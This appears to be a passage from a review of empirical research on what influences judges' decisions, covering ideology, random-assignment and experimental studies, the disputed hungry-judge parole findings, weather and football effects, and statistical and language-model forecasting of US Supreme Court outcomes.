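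A second objection, an older one from law professors, is that weighing values is part of a judge's job. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, give the example of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade" without defining the phrase. Justice William Douglas read it as protecting a decentralised economy, while Robert Bork read it as protecting consumers' welfare. Each reading suited its author's politics, but a judge has to adopt some theory of what the Act is for. Deciding the case by a litigant's religion, or to help a presidential candidate, would not be part of the job. A regression on the appointing president's party counts both kinds of influence as ideology.

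Gillman counts a judge as following the law if the decision rests on the judge's honest understanding of it. Segal and Spaeth answer that this makes the legal account untestable. They ask only that law measurably influence decisions, not that it determine them. If we can say only that judges convince themselves they are following the law, they argue, the legal account explains nothing. They are right about prediction. But a correlation between decisions and ideology does not always show a departure from the stated criteria, because vague criteria permit more than one answer.

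Researchers also have to decide which votes count as liberal. They usually go by who won, so a vote for a criminal defendant or a trade union is liberal. *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 presidential election, shows the difficulty. The majority relied on a broad reading of the right to equal protection, which would normally count as liberal, but the Republican candidate won. Spaeth coded the decision as conservative in his widely used database, and told a conference that he had no rule for choosing between the two approaches. Segal and Spaeth, in their reply to Gillman, cite reliability checks of 98.6% for decisions under Chief Justice Earl Warren and 99.5% under Warren Burger. High reliability means that the coding is consistent, but not necessarily that it separates ideology from law.

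Herbert Kritzer, another contributor to the symposium, looked for law's influence in how justices' votes changed over time. He and Mark Richards compared votes on police searches before and after *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), which required courts to judge probable cause by all the circumstances together. A lower court's finding of probable cause had no measurable influence on the justices before *Gates*, but afterwards it made them significantly more likely to uphold the search. The pattern held when they included only justices who were on the Court when *Gates* was decided.

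Segal and Spaeth countered that a conservative majority had created the new rule and then continued to vote conservatively, so the change could reflect policy preferences. They proposed a better test: looking at justices who opposed a new rule. If these justices start giving weight to a factor only after the Court makes it part of the law, their policy preferences can't easily explain the change.

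### Judges assigned by lot

Many lower courts, like New York's bail courts, assign judges to cases at random or nearly at random, so any lasting difference between two judges' rulings must come from the judges.

The largest differences are in asylum cases. Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues reported in 2007 that Colombian applicants in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and 88% before another in the same building. A gap that large leaves little doubt that the judge affected the outcome, but it doesn't show which judge was closer to the law or why they differed.

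Party has a smaller effect in the federal appeals courts, which normally sit in panels of three. Cass Sunstein and colleagues found in *Are Judges Political?* (2006) that Democratic appointees cast liberal votes about 12 percentage points more often than Republican appointees. The study concentrated on areas of law where one would expect politics to matter, but some of these, such as criminal appeals, showed no party difference.

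*Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) reviews similar research on judges' personal characteristics, mostly in courts below the Supreme Court. These characteristics tend to matter when the case is about them. For example, male and female judges rule much alike except in cases that involve gender, such as workplace discrimination. In gender-related cases, judges with at least one daughter were 7% more likely to vote for the woman suing than judges without daughters, but having daughters made no difference in other cases. African-American judges were twice as likely as other judges to find violations of the Voting Rights Act, and they upheld affirmative action plans 90% of the time, compared with 80% for other judges. In racial harassment cases, plaintiffs won 42% of the time before African-American judges, 21% before white judges and 16% before Hispanic judges.

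Even when cases are assigned to judges at random, such comparisons don't isolate the effect of race or party. Random assignment doesn't determine which judges are Democrats or have daughters, and Democratic appointees may differ from Republican ones in age, career and many other ways. Rachlinski and Wistrich add that lawyers may argue a case differently before a black judge, and that a gap between two groups of judges doesn't show which group is departing from the law.

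A study of sentencing in Cook County, Illinois, used the random assignment of cases to judges to test whether race influenced their decisions. Black defendants received harsher sentences than white defendants, but their cases might have differed in ways that the records did not capture. Because every judge drew from the same pool of cases, such differences should have produced about the same racial gap for each judge. Some judges had a much larger gap than others, which indicates that at least some judges treated race as relevant, although many may not have.

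Judges on the same panel also influence one another. In voting rights cases, a single Democrat or African-American on a panel changed how the other two judges voted. In sex discrimination cases, women who sued did better when the panel included one female judge, although her two male colleagues could have outvoted her. Richard Revesz found that judges' votes also depended on their colleagues in challenges to health and safety regulations in the D.C. Circuit, Edwards's court.

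Edwards sees judges' influence on one another as deliberation, in which they listen to each other and look for the right answer. The evidence also fits another account, in which two judges give way to a third to avoid a dissent. Votes alone aren't enough to tell whether the two were persuaded or just gave way. Either way, the verdict depends partly on who sat on the panel.

### Disputes that never reach a judge

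George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that the disputes courts decide are an unusual sample. Litigation is expensive, so two sides who expect the same ruling usually do better to settle. Most cases that go to judgment are ones in which the two sides' predictions differ because the outcome is uncertain. Yates and Coggins explain that in the basic model, plaintiffs win about half of these cases whatever the legal standard is. Easy cases, in which any judge would apply the law the same way, are largely missing from the data.

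Suppose the law is so clear in 900 of 1,000 disputes that nobody litigates them. In the other 100, liberal judges find for the plaintiff 60% of the time and conservative judges 40%. A study of the judgments would find an ideological effect of 20 percentage points. But replacing every conservative judge with a liberal one would change the result in only 20 of the 1,000 disputes, or 2%.

The selection of cases can also hide ideology. In a defence of empirical legal research, Revesz pointed out that if everyone knows all the judges in a court are hostile to a certain kind of claim, people with such claims settle for little or never sue. The claims that the judges' ideology would have defeated then don't appear in the data, so a study of the remaining cases underestimates the influence of ideology.

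Kahan and colleagues argue that as long as expectations about the ruling affect which disputes go to court, the decided cases are not representative, and nobody knows how many are missing or what would have decided them. Some researchers dismiss this problem because plaintiffs do not win half of all cases, but Kahan and colleagues reply that the argument doesn't depend on that figure.

The objection has less force where the parties can rarely settle. Asylum seekers cannot normally negotiate their status with the government, and a judge has to rule on bail even when the answer is obvious. Settlement therefore cannot easily explain the large differences between asylum judges. The objection has more force at the Supreme Court, because the justices pick from cases that litigants have already chosen to pursue. Segal and Spaeth partly accept this, since one condition of their model is that the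 justices control their docket. Kritzer likewise thinks that the Court takes cases because precedent and the text of the law give no clear answer. The correlation of 0.76 therefore describes how justices differ in cases where the law leaves them room to disagree.

### Experiments with sitting judges

In experiments, researchers choose the case and give it to every judge, so the selection of disputes does not affect the results. Rachlinski, a law professor, and Wistrich, a federal magistrate judge, have run many such experiments with colleagues. Typically, two groups of judges each read one version of a case, and the two versions differ only in a detail that should not affect the ruling (a counterfactual pair).

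In one experiment, Arizona trial judges read about a student accused of sexual assault who said the woman had consented. Of those who read the basic version, 49% convicted. The others also read that the defence had offered testimony about the woman's sexual habits, which Arizona law excludes. Most of them ruled the testimony inadmissible, but only 20% convicted. In another experiment, Minnesota judges set punitive damages against a man who had dumped toxic chemicals in a lake. The median award was $1 million when he came from Minnesota and $1.75 million when he came from Wisconsin.

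Sympathy also affected how judges read the law. They interpreted a medical marijuana statute more generously for a defendant dying of bone cancer than for a 19-year-old with seizures. They were more likely to find a jail's strip-search policy unconstitutional when a student protester challenged it than when an armed robber did. Other researchers simulated a war-crimes appeal and found that the identity of the accused swayed federal judges more than precedent did.

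Race had a less consistent effect. In a hypothetical battery case, white judges convicted 73% of white defendants and 80% of black defendants, while black judges convicted 92% of white defendants and 50% of black defendants. But white judges treated black and white defendants identically in another experiment that stated the defendants' race clearly, and an experiment with bankruptcy judges found no effect of race.

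Judges sometimes resisted influences that might be expected to sway them. For instance, knowing that a search had turned up evidence did not affect their judgments of whether the police had probable cause for it. Epstein and Waterbury cite this study as an example of hindsight bias, but Rachlinski, who co-wrote it, and Wistrich report that it found none. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that the judges avoided this bias because they relied on case law instead of estimating probabilities.

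The size of these effects doesn't carry over directly to real courts. An experiment has to use a fairly balanced case, because a detail can't change a verdict that is already certain. Rachlinski and Wistrich also acknowledge that researchers look for judges' failings, which probably makes judges seem worse than they are.

### Judges and the public on the same cases

Kahan and colleagues designed an experiment to separate political bias from legitimate disagreement about the law. They recruited 253 state judges, 800 members of the public, and groups of lawyers and law students. They classified participants by whether they favoured traditional hierarchy or equality, and whether they put the individual or the community first. Participants interpreted two ambiguous statutes, and the researchers varied a politically charged detail that had no bearing on what the statutes meant.

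In one case, people had left large, reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve, and the question was whether the containers counted as "junk" or "debris". Half of the participants read that the containers were for migrants crossing the border illegally, and the other half read that they were for workers building a border fence.

Among members of the public who favoured hierarchy and individualism, 77% found a violation when the water was for migrants, but only 41% did when it was for the fence builders. Among those who favoured equality and community, 52% found a violation in the migrant version and 74% in the fence-builder version. In both versions, a clear majority of judges found no violation, and the small differences between judges of different outlooks did not follow the public's political pattern.

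The second case concerned a police officer who had leaked confidential information to a family planning centre. When the centre opposed abortion, 60% of the egalitarian individualists among the public found a violation, compared with 39% of those who favoured hierarchy and community. When it supported abortion rights, the figures were 52% and 53%. Large majorities of judges found a violation in both versions. Lawyers also showed no sign of political bias in either case, while the law students fell between the lawyers and the public.

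Outside the legal problems, the judges were polarised over climate change and legalising marijuana, as the public was, so they were not simply more moderate people. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience teach people to notice what matters in a legal problem. They call this ability "situation sense", a term from the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, and it seems to work only within the law.

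This is good evidence against the view that judges simply decide cases according to their politics, but the judges were volunteers, mostly recruited at judicial conferences, and their answers had no consequences. The researchers calculated that samples of this size had at least an 80% chance of revealing a bias half as large as the public's, so the study could have missed a much smaller one. They also deliberately excluded questions where a judge's values have a legitimate role, such as the meaning of "restraint of trade". The study therefore does not contradict Segal and Spaeth's findings about the Supreme Court, where such questions are common.

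These experiments and those on sympathy for litigants measure different things, so their results need not conflict. Kahan and colleagues tested whether judges with opposing outlooks would shift in opposite directions, while Rachlinski and Wistrich tested whether a detail would shift judges as a group. Most judges, whatever their politics, probably feel more sympathy for a dying man than for a teenager with seizures. Judges can therefore be free of partisan bias in such a case and still share a preference that the law does not recognise.

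### Whether writing reasons helps

Judges often have to explain their verdicts in writing. Rachlinski and Wistrich think this should help, because a judge who struggles to write an opinion supporting a first impression may discover that the impression was wrong. They suggest that even a short private note could have this effect. They base this advice on general research into careful thinking, not on an experiment that required only some judges to write reasons.

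The indirect evidence is mixed. The federal sentencing guidelines required judges to explain any sentence outside the recommended range. This requirement may have narrowed gaps by sex and race, but women still received more reductions than men, and white defendants more than black defendants, after researchers controlled for the type of crime.

Judges can also choose their reasons strategically. Before 2005, a judge who wanted to sentence below the guidelines' range could point to mitigating facts or argue that the guidelines did not cover the case. Appeals courts examined arguments about coverage more closely than findings of fact. Max Schanzenbach and Emerson Tiller found that Democratic appointees gave shorter sentences overall and relied more on findings of fact when the appeals judges above them were mostly Republican.

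Even sincere judges may misstate the reasons for their decisions. Federal courts decide whether two trademarks are confusingly similar using tests that list more than eight factors. Barton Beebe found that two of them, the similarity of the marks and how closely the products compete, largely determined the outcome. Judges setting bail said that they weighed a defendant's record, job and ties to the community, but their decisions followed the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. This was partly because prosecutors consider many of the same facts, but the recommendation still had its own effect in hypothetical cases that varied it separately.

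Checking people's decisions may reduce bias more than asking them to explain those decisions. Baseball umpires showed racial preferences in calling balls and strikes, but not when they knew a machine was checking their calls. Courts rarely have such a check, because most rulings have no independent answer to compare them with.

### How much is left to law

According to Rachlinski and Wistrich, no study gives a usable estimate of the share of all cases that politics, prejudice or other errors distort. More can be said about particular courts.

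Trial courts make the final decision in more than 80% of cases, and the evidence of political influence is weaker there. Lee Epstein, William Landes and Richard Posner found that Republican and Democratic appointees to the federal trial courts decided cases alike, although both responded to the politics of the appeals judges above them. The sentencing study did find a party difference. Personal influences seem strongest where trial-level judges have wide discretion and their decisions are unlikely to be reviewed, as in asylum and bail hearings.

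Gillman quotes figures that Edwards published on one appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, from 1995 to 1997. Judges dissented in only 2% to 3% of all cases and in 11% to 13% of those with a published opinion. In 47 of the 94 dissents, the dissenter was an appointee of one party and the two judges in the majority were appointees of the other. Edwards took these figures as very strong evidence that judges agree on what the law requires.

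The low rate of dissent supports Edwards, but the pattern among the 94 dissents does not. In half of them, the dissenter faced two judges of the other party. On a court of eleven judges divided as evenly as possible between the parties, this would happen only about 27% of the time if panels and dissenters were random. Even so, these party-line dissents occurred in only about 6% of published cases and 1% to 1.5% of all cases. These figures leave out cases in which a different panel would have agreed unanimously on a different result, which is the kind of influence Revesz's findings suggest.

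Ideology explains much of the disagreement among Supreme Court justices, but many of their decisions are unanimous. Kritzer suspects that law accounts for many of these. Segal and Spaeth suggest that some lower-court rulings are so far to the left or right that every justice wants to reverse them, but they have no direct evidence for this and concede that there may be another explanation. Differences in the justices' attitudes cannot explain a unanimous vote, which could reflect the law or preferences that all nine share.

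## Hunger, weather and football results: evidence and failed replications

Hunger, the weather and football results vary from day to day, unlike a judge's politics and background, and have nothing to do with the case. Law professors can defend some influence of a judge's values as part of the job, but no theory of law justifies letting a judge's hunger affect a parole decision. A model that sees only case files would mostly average such influences out. They are still relevant to how closely verdicts follow the law, and some of the most widely cited evidence that judges depart from it concerns them.

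### Parole hearings between meals

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) tested the caricature that justice depends on what the judge ate for breakfast. The data were 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges on 50 days over ten months. The judges sat on two Israeli parole boards, which handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. Most of the prisoners wanted parole, and the others wanted a change in their terms, such as the removal of a tracking device. Each judge decided between 14 and 35 cases a day, spending about six minutes on each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions.

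Judges ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time at the start of a session. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the break. All eight judges ruled for prisoners more often at the start of sessions than at the end. The pattern remained when Danziger and colleagues controlled for the severity of the crime, time served, previous imprisonments and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation plan. They also controlled for the share of requests the judge had already granted that day, in case judges were working to a quota.

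Danziger and colleagues tentatively suggest that repeated decisions tire judges, who then take the easier option of leaving things as they are. Favourable rulings took longer (7.4 minutes against 5.2) and their written verdicts were nearly twice as long, so refusing seems to have been less work. But the study did not measure fatigue or mood, and because the judges ate in every break, it could not separate the effect of food from that of rest. When the analysis included both the number of cases and the minutes since the last break, only the number of cases predicted the ruling. This suggests the strain of deciding more than hunger, although the two measures were closely correlated.

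The fall to nearly zero also depends on few cases. Sessions before lunch ranged from 2 cases to 28, so few of them reached the later positions. In their supplement, Danziger and colleagues note that over the first 80% of cases in each session, the rate fell by about 45 percentage points instead of 65. They suggest this smaller drop as a reason why nobody had noticed the fall. None of the 23 defence lawyers they surveyed mentioned case order as influencing the outcome, and 15 of 16 board members thought it made no difference.

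The interpretation holds only if early and late cases are alike. If weaker cases tend to come later, a judge who follows the law exactly will also refuse more prisoners as the session goes on. Danziger and colleagues argued that judges chose their breaks without knowing what the next case was, and that a prisoner's place in the order depended on when the lawyer arrived. The case characteristics they recorded barely changed with position. In Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011), Rachlinski calls the finding too neat to be plausible and suspects that the judges had ordered their cases without the researchers realising it.

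### Prisoners without lawyers

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard asked people involved in the hearings, including a panel judge, how the boards worked, and concluded that the order of cases was not random. Boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without lawyers usually went last. Prisoners without lawyers win parole less often, so the success rate would fall towards each break and recover afterwards even if the judges never tired. The original account also held that the order depended on when lawyers arrived, which can't explain the place of a prisoner who has no lawyer.

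Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also objected that the study counted deferrals as refusals. Deferrals made up 48% of that category, and a board that postpones a decision for a month has not rejected the request.

In their reply, Danziger and colleagues added legal representation to every regression and found that case order and meal breaks still predicted the rulings. The result also held when they left out the deferrals. They had records of each prisoner's prison for only five days, but on those days prisoners from the same prison appeared both before and after a break. Prison staff told them again that lawyers were served in order of arrival.

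This is a good answer to the claim that lawyers explain the whole pattern. But the reply gives no new estimate of the size of the decline, so it doesn't show how much of the pattern lawyers explain.

### A judge who watches the clock

In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) found the effect suspiciously large. A fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a standardised difference of 1.96, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. When 23 laboratories jointly repeated an experiment on mental depletion, they found a difference of 0.04. Fatigue may well be stronger in a courtroom than in a laboratory, but the gap between 0.04 and 1.96 is very large.

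Glöckner simulated a judge who makes no mistakes. The judge hears 10,000 cases in random order, and 36% of them deserve a favourable ruling, as in the Israeli data. Those cases take 7.37 minutes on average and the others 5.21. A session lasts up to an hour. If the next case looks likely to run over, the judge takes a break and hears it first in the next session.

If five minutes remain in a session, only 12% of the favourable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Out of 100 possible next cases, about 4 favourable and 29 unfavourable ones would fit, so only about 13% of the cases the judge is willing to start will end in a favourable ruling. The longer cases that didn't fit go first in the next session and raise its initial success rate. In the simulation, the success rate starts at about 45% and falls towards zero, although the judge decides every case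 on its merits.

This requires the judge to guess how long a case will take. Danziger and colleagues report that judges received the details only when the prisoner appeared, but Glöckner thinks rough cues, such as the amount of material or the presence of a lawyer, might have been enough. Glöckner also simulated a judge with no foresight, who stops after the case that crosses the time limit, and this alone produced no decline. But Danziger and colleagues left the last 5% of cases in each session out of their graph, and the case that crosses the limit is more often a long, favourable one. When Glöckner left out the same share of cases and let successive rulings correlate slightly, a decline of about 15 points appeared.

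One result in the original supplement fits this account. Judges were more likely to take a break when they had granted a larger share of requests that day. Granting a request takes longer, so one would expect this pattern if judges timed their breaks by the clock.

Glöckner acknowledges that the simulation starts sessions at 45% instead of 65% and can't easily explain the high rate first thing in the morning, since boards were unlikely to hold a case over to another day and panel. Glöckner estimates that time management could account for a decline of 15 to 45 points, depending on how much the judges could foresee. Testing this required the original rulings, which Danziger and colleagues could not share because the people who had given them access did not allow it.

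### More data from the same setting

In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), including two of the original researchers, analysed another set of parole rulings from the same setting. They collected 2,360 cases from 2005, 2006 and 2008 and used 804 rulings on new parole requests. The success rate fell from about 60% to around 30% over a session, less than half the original decline. They suggest the decline may be smaller partly because they kept the last cases in each session.

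Weinshall-Margel and Shapard were right that prisoners without lawyers tended to appear later. The first three prisoners in a session were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than the rest, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole. Multiplying the two gives a difference of about 3 points in the parole rate. Even if the gap in representation were several times larger over a whole session, it could not produce a 30-point decline. Meier and colleagues also found the decline both among prisoners with lawyers and among those without.

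They found little support for Glöckner's explanation. If judges had pushed long cases into the next session, sessions would have opened with longer cases, but case length hardly changed with position in the session. The decline remained when they dropped the final case or the last five minutes of each session. It was smaller, but still sizeable, when they dropped the first three or the last three cases.

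The new data give a different reason for doubt. Meier and colleagues followed the prisoners for several years and found that the chance of returning to prison rose by roughly one percentage point with each later position in a session. They treat the order as arbitrary and conclude that refusing parole makes people more likely to reoffend. They estimate that parole lowers the chance of a return to prison by 64 percentage points for prisoners whose release depended on their place in the queue. The margin of error is wide, but the estimated effect is huge for a sample in which 42% returned. Prisoners who appeared later may also have been worse risks in ways the files didn't record, which would have given the judges some reason to refuse more of them.

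Meier and colleagues calculate that unrecorded differences would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to explain away the decline. Yet it remains unclear how the order of cases came about. The 2011 paper attributed it to when lawyers arrived, but officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service had set it at random, with traffic causing some changes. Meier and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from Ori Plonsky and others, who found that asylum judges, deciding up to five cases a day, were less likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants.

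There is fairly strong evidence of some decline in favorable rulings in these parole hearings, but only weak evidence that they fell to nearly zero. Nobody has shown that hunger was the cause.

### Hot days and asylum

Heyes and Saberian (2019), in *Temperature and Decisions*, studied how outdoor temperature affected US immigration judges in 207,000 court cases. They found that a 10°F rise reduced favourable decisions by 6.55%, even though the judges worked in climate-controlled buildings. Since judges granted only about 16% of applications, that is a drop of about 1.1 percentage points. The weather on the day before or after had almost no effect, which seemed to rule out season as the explanation.

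Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, traced the result to errors and the choice of years. Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, reviewed the dispute as a judge would and described the errors. Heyes and Saberian averaged the weather from 6 am to 4 pm in Greenwich time instead of local time. They matched the court in Arlington, Virginia, with weather from Arlington, Texas. They also counted withdrawn or abandoned applications, 27% of the total, as denials.

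Correcting the errors cut the estimate by two-thirds and left it indistinguishable from zero. When Spamann extended the data from 2000–2004 to 1990–2019, the estimate changed sign, and the grant rate was about 0.3 percentage points higher for each additional 10°F. Spamann doesn't conclude that heat makes judges generous. An analysis of federal judges' sentences from 1992 to 2003 found no effect of temperature or other weather.

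Spamann also criticized Heyes and Saberian for treating the date in their data as the hearing date, when it was the date on which the judge completed the case. In 40% of the cases decided on the merits, the judge completed the case after the last hearing. Courts schedule hearings without knowing the weather, but a judge who completes a case later can choose the day. Spamann suggested to Roodman that judges who dislike refusing people face to face may put off their denials, then write them up on hot days when they would rather stay indoors. Denials would then cluster on hot days even if the heat didn't change any rulings.

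Heyes and Saberian replied in *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions"* (2022). They corrected several errors and acknowledged Spamann's finding about other years, but called their main results "qualitatively unchanged". Their new estimate was a fall of 0.97 points, about twice its standard error. They obtained it after excluding Chinese applicants, who made up about a quarter of the sample. Many of these applicants had used a special channel for people fleeing coercive population control, which had different criteria and an annual cap. Roodman takes their argument to be that judges had less discretion in such cases, so temperature could influence their decisions less.

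The data don't support that argument. Roodman points out that judges disagreed about Chinese applicants as widely as about others. In one court, one judge granted asylum to none of the Chinese applicants and another to 90%. If judges had little discretion, temperature should have had little effect on these applicants. Yet applying Heyes and Saberian's revised method to them alone gives a strong effect in the opposite direction. Roodman also checked a secondary result on parole in California. The revised estimate for 2012–15 was a fall of 3.6 points for each 10°F, but the same method gave only 0.4 points for 2016–19, which is indistinguishable from zero.

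Roodman concludes that the only viable explanation is filtration, the tendency of researchers, referees and editors to keep the analyses that give a striking result. Filtration doesn't require dishonesty. In a 1957 satire, LaMont Cole used random numbers as a unicorn's metabolic measurements and found a daily rhythm in them by trying different ways of averaging. Heyes and Saberian's analysis included six weather variables and three measures of air pollution, and any of the nine could have become the headline result. Filtration can rarely be proved in a single study. Roodman's case rests largely on the lack of any theory of why heat would affect decisions about non-Chinese applicants in 2000–2004 but not decisions in the larger samples.

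Heat could still have an effect elsewhere. Roodman mentions studies in Texas and India that found harsher outcomes on hot days, and one in New South Wales that found essentially no effect. None of these studies has had scrutiny comparable to Spamann's.

### The day after a football match

In *Mood and the malleability of moral reasoning*, Chen and Loecher (2025) examined 1.5 million US decisions over three decades. Immigration judges granted asylum petitions 1.4 percentage points more often on the day after their city's professional football team won than on the day after it lost. After a win, federal district judges imposed prison sentences 0.6 percentage points less often and gave 5% longer probation sentences.

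An earlier draft of *Mood and the Malleability of Moral Reasoning* (Chen and Loecher, 2016), revised in 2019, reports these figures differently from the published version. In the draft, the 0.6 is a percentage increase in the length of prison sentences after a loss, while in the published version it is a difference in how often judges send people to prison. The asylum figure is "1.4%" in the draft and 1.4 percentage points in the published version, which is a large difference when judges grant only a minority of petitions. The published figures are the ones to use, but people who cite the draft may be describing a different effect.

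Football results are a promising natural experiment because judges can't influence them and they have no bearing on anyone's asylum claim. They could still affect the lawyers or the applicants. However, Chen and Loecher report that the effect on district judges appeared only among those born in the state where they now live, who are presumably more likely to care about the local team. This is good evidence that judges' own mood affects sentencing, but the comparison doesn't cover immigration judges, for whom the reported effect is larger. In asylum cases, the effect fell mainly on applicants without lawyers.

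Chen and Loecher also report that bad weather has the opposite effect of a win, which is hard to reconcile with Spamann's finding of no weather effects on federal sentencing. They separately trained a machine-learning model to predict how far sentences depart from the federal guidelines, and found that temperature and match scores improved its predictions. But temperature varies with place and season, so it could improve predictions without influencing judges. Chen and Loecher try to remove such overlap statistically.

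### Fasting in Ramadan

Sultan Mehmood, Avner Seror and Daniel Chen found that Muslim judges in Pakistan and India acquitted more criminal defendants when Ramadan fasts were longer, the opposite of what we would expect if hunger made judges harsh. Each additional hour of fasting raised their acquittal rate by about 10%. Observant Muslims eat and drink nothing in daylight during Ramadan, so the length of the fast depends on latitude and season. The season shifts from year to year because the Islamic calendar is lunar. Fasting is also a religious practice, so the result may reflect devotion more than hunger.

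Wu (2025), in *A Computational and Robustness Reproduction of "Ramadan Fasting Increases Leniency in Judges"*, reran the analysis with the original data and code, found no errors and obtained the same figures. The result for the Pakistani judges held when Wu used different control variables and when Wu calculated the standard errors by grouping cases by judge, but it was no longer statistically significant when Wu grouped them by month.

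Grouping cases allows for unmeasured influences they may share. If a new police policy led to weaker prosecutions for a month, acquittals would rise in many courts at once, and treating those cases as independent would exaggerate the evidence. Wu regards the finding as robust overall, but the monthly test deserves more weight than the others. Within one country, the length of the fast varies mainly from one Ramadan to the next, so even a very large number of cases provides only a few independent comparisons. The effect may be real, but its size is much less certain than you would expect from the number of cases. Wu's check also used the original data, so it couldn't test whether the result would hold in other years or countries.

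### Small effects need a fairer comparison

The two best-known findings held up worst when re-examined. The decline in parole rulings shrank by more than half with new data, and the temperature effect disappeared. The football effect has held up but is small. It would change about 14 in 1,000 asylum decisions, far fewer than the choice of judge can change.

In all these studies, the cases decided under the two conditions must be as similar as if they had been assigned at random. The smaller the effect, the smaller the difference between the groups that could explain it. Lawyers could have caused a difference of about 3 points in the parole data, which matters little against a 30-point decline but is twice the size of the football effect. A very large dataset reduces random error but doesn't make the two groups more alike.

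## What models that predict court decisions rely on

Most research on hunger, weather and ideology tested for an influence on judges that researchers already suspected. Researchers can build a prediction model without suspecting any particular influence. They train it on past cases and their outcomes, and it learns whichever features help predict those outcomes. The researchers then try to work out which features matter. High accuracy doesn't show whether those features reflect the law, another influence on judges, or leakage of the outcome into the model's input.

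### Six facts about a case

Before the US Supreme Court heard each case in the term that began in October 2002, a statistical model and a group of legal experts both forecast the result. Martin, Quinn and colleagues, in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, describe the contest. They fitted the model to all 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided, using six facts about each:

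- the federal circuit it came from
- the area of law
- the type of party bringing the appeal, such as an employer or the US government
- the type of party on the other side
- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative
- whether the party appealing called a law or practice unconstitutional

The model had no access to precedents, the wording of statutes or the parties' arguments, and Martin and colleagues call it "essentially nonlegal".

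The model was a set of decision trees, each a series of questions about a case. Two trees predicted whether the Court would rule unanimously in a liberal or a conservative direction. If they gave no clear answer, nine more trees predicted the justices' individual votes. The first question in Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's tree was whether the lower court's ruling was liberal. If it was, the tree predicted that she would vote to reverse. That term the Court heard two challenges to affirmative action in university admissions, one to a law school's policy and one to an undergraduate policy. The six facts the model used were the same in both cases, so the tree made the same prediction for both. O'Connor voted to uphold only the law school's policy, so the prediction was right in only one of them.

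The 83 experts included 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of them had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. They forecast cases in their own fields and could use any information they liked. The model predicted 75.0% of 68 outcomes correctly, while 59.1% of the experts' forecasts were right. The experts did slightly better on individual votes, at 67.9% against the model's 66.7%. They did worst on O'Connor, and because her vote often decided the case, those errors hurt their forecasts of outcomes. Pooling the experts' forecasts narrows the gap. When a majority of the experts on a case agreed, that majority was right 65.6% of the time, and with so few cases the remaining difference could be chance.

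The experts did better than the model on cases about judicial power, which mostly involved technical questions of procedure. In one, the Court had to decide whether a statute's wording prevented a defendant from moving a case from state to federal court. All three experts correctly predicted that the Court would unanimously affirm, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. Martin and colleagues suggest that statutory text and precedent mattered more in such cases, but there were only eight.

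Martin and colleagues also warn against reading the trees as causal. O'Connor's tree predicted a vote to affirm when a conservative ruling came from the Second Circuit, but they think this probably reflects how the Court chooses its cases. A model could also rely on a proxy. If the government appealed only when its case was strong, the model could learn to favour the government even if the justices ignored who was appealing. The model's success shows that six crude facts correlate with outcomes, but it doesn't establish that the justices decided on those facts or that the law had little influence.

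### Forecasting a court that usually reverses

The Supreme Court tends to take cases in which it suspects the lower court was wrong, so it reverses most of the rulings it reviews. A model can therefore look accurate by predicting reversal nearly every time. Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman (2017) built a model that correctly predicted about 70% of outcomes and 72% of votes in cases from 1816 to 2015. Chen (2018) noted in slides that the Court reverses about 70% of the time and that an earlier version of the Katz model predicted close cases poorly. Comparing the model's accuracy with that reversal rate is only a rough test, because the data span two centuries, but it shows why a forecast needs a baseline.

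Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, tested a much richer model on 56 cases and 501 votes from the term that began in October 2024. The model was Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, further trained on the terms from 2010 to 2023. Its input came from the lower court's ruling, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument, where the justices question each side's lawyers. Other language models first condensed these documents into a structured list of features, including the legal stakes, how often each justice questioned each side and how critical the questions were.

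Stiglitz also refitted the older models to the same term, with some simplifications.

| Forecast for the 2024 term | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict reversal | 65% | 73% |
| Six-fact model | 68% | 72% |
| Katz model, using only facts known at oral argument | 68% | 73% |
| Stiglitz's model without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
| Stiglitz's full model | 74% | 82% |
| Human forecasters on a prediction website | 81% | 76% |

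On case outcomes, the older models did no better than predicting reversal every time. Stiglitz's full model got 46 cases right, compared with 41 for that rule. This five-case lead is encouraging, but it comes from one term and could easily shrink in another. The model's lead on votes is more convincing, although votes in the same case are not independent. The model was weakest at identifying affirmances, finding seven of the 15 and only one of the six that were unanimous. Stiglitz thinks it defaults to predicting reversal when the signals in a case are weak.

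Results by area of law suggest that the briefs and arguments may help with technical questions. The full model correctly predicted 11 of 12 judicial power cases, an area where the experts had beaten the six-fact model, but only 6 of 10 criminal procedure cases.

When Stiglitz retrained the model without oral argument, it found only three of the 15 affirmances and did slightly worse on outcomes than the always-reverse rule. The other documents, in the condensed form the model received, improved its forecasts of votes but gave it no advantage on outcomes. Much of the benefit of oral argument may have come from signs of how the justices were already leaning. Chief Justice John Roberts studied 28 cases and found that the side that got more questions lost 86% of the time. A lawyer can reasonably use that pattern to forecast a decision, but the number of questions is not a legal reason to rule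 against anyone. If the aim is to test what a model has learned about law, using the pattern is close to leakage, because the questions may partly reveal a verdict that the Court has not yet announced.

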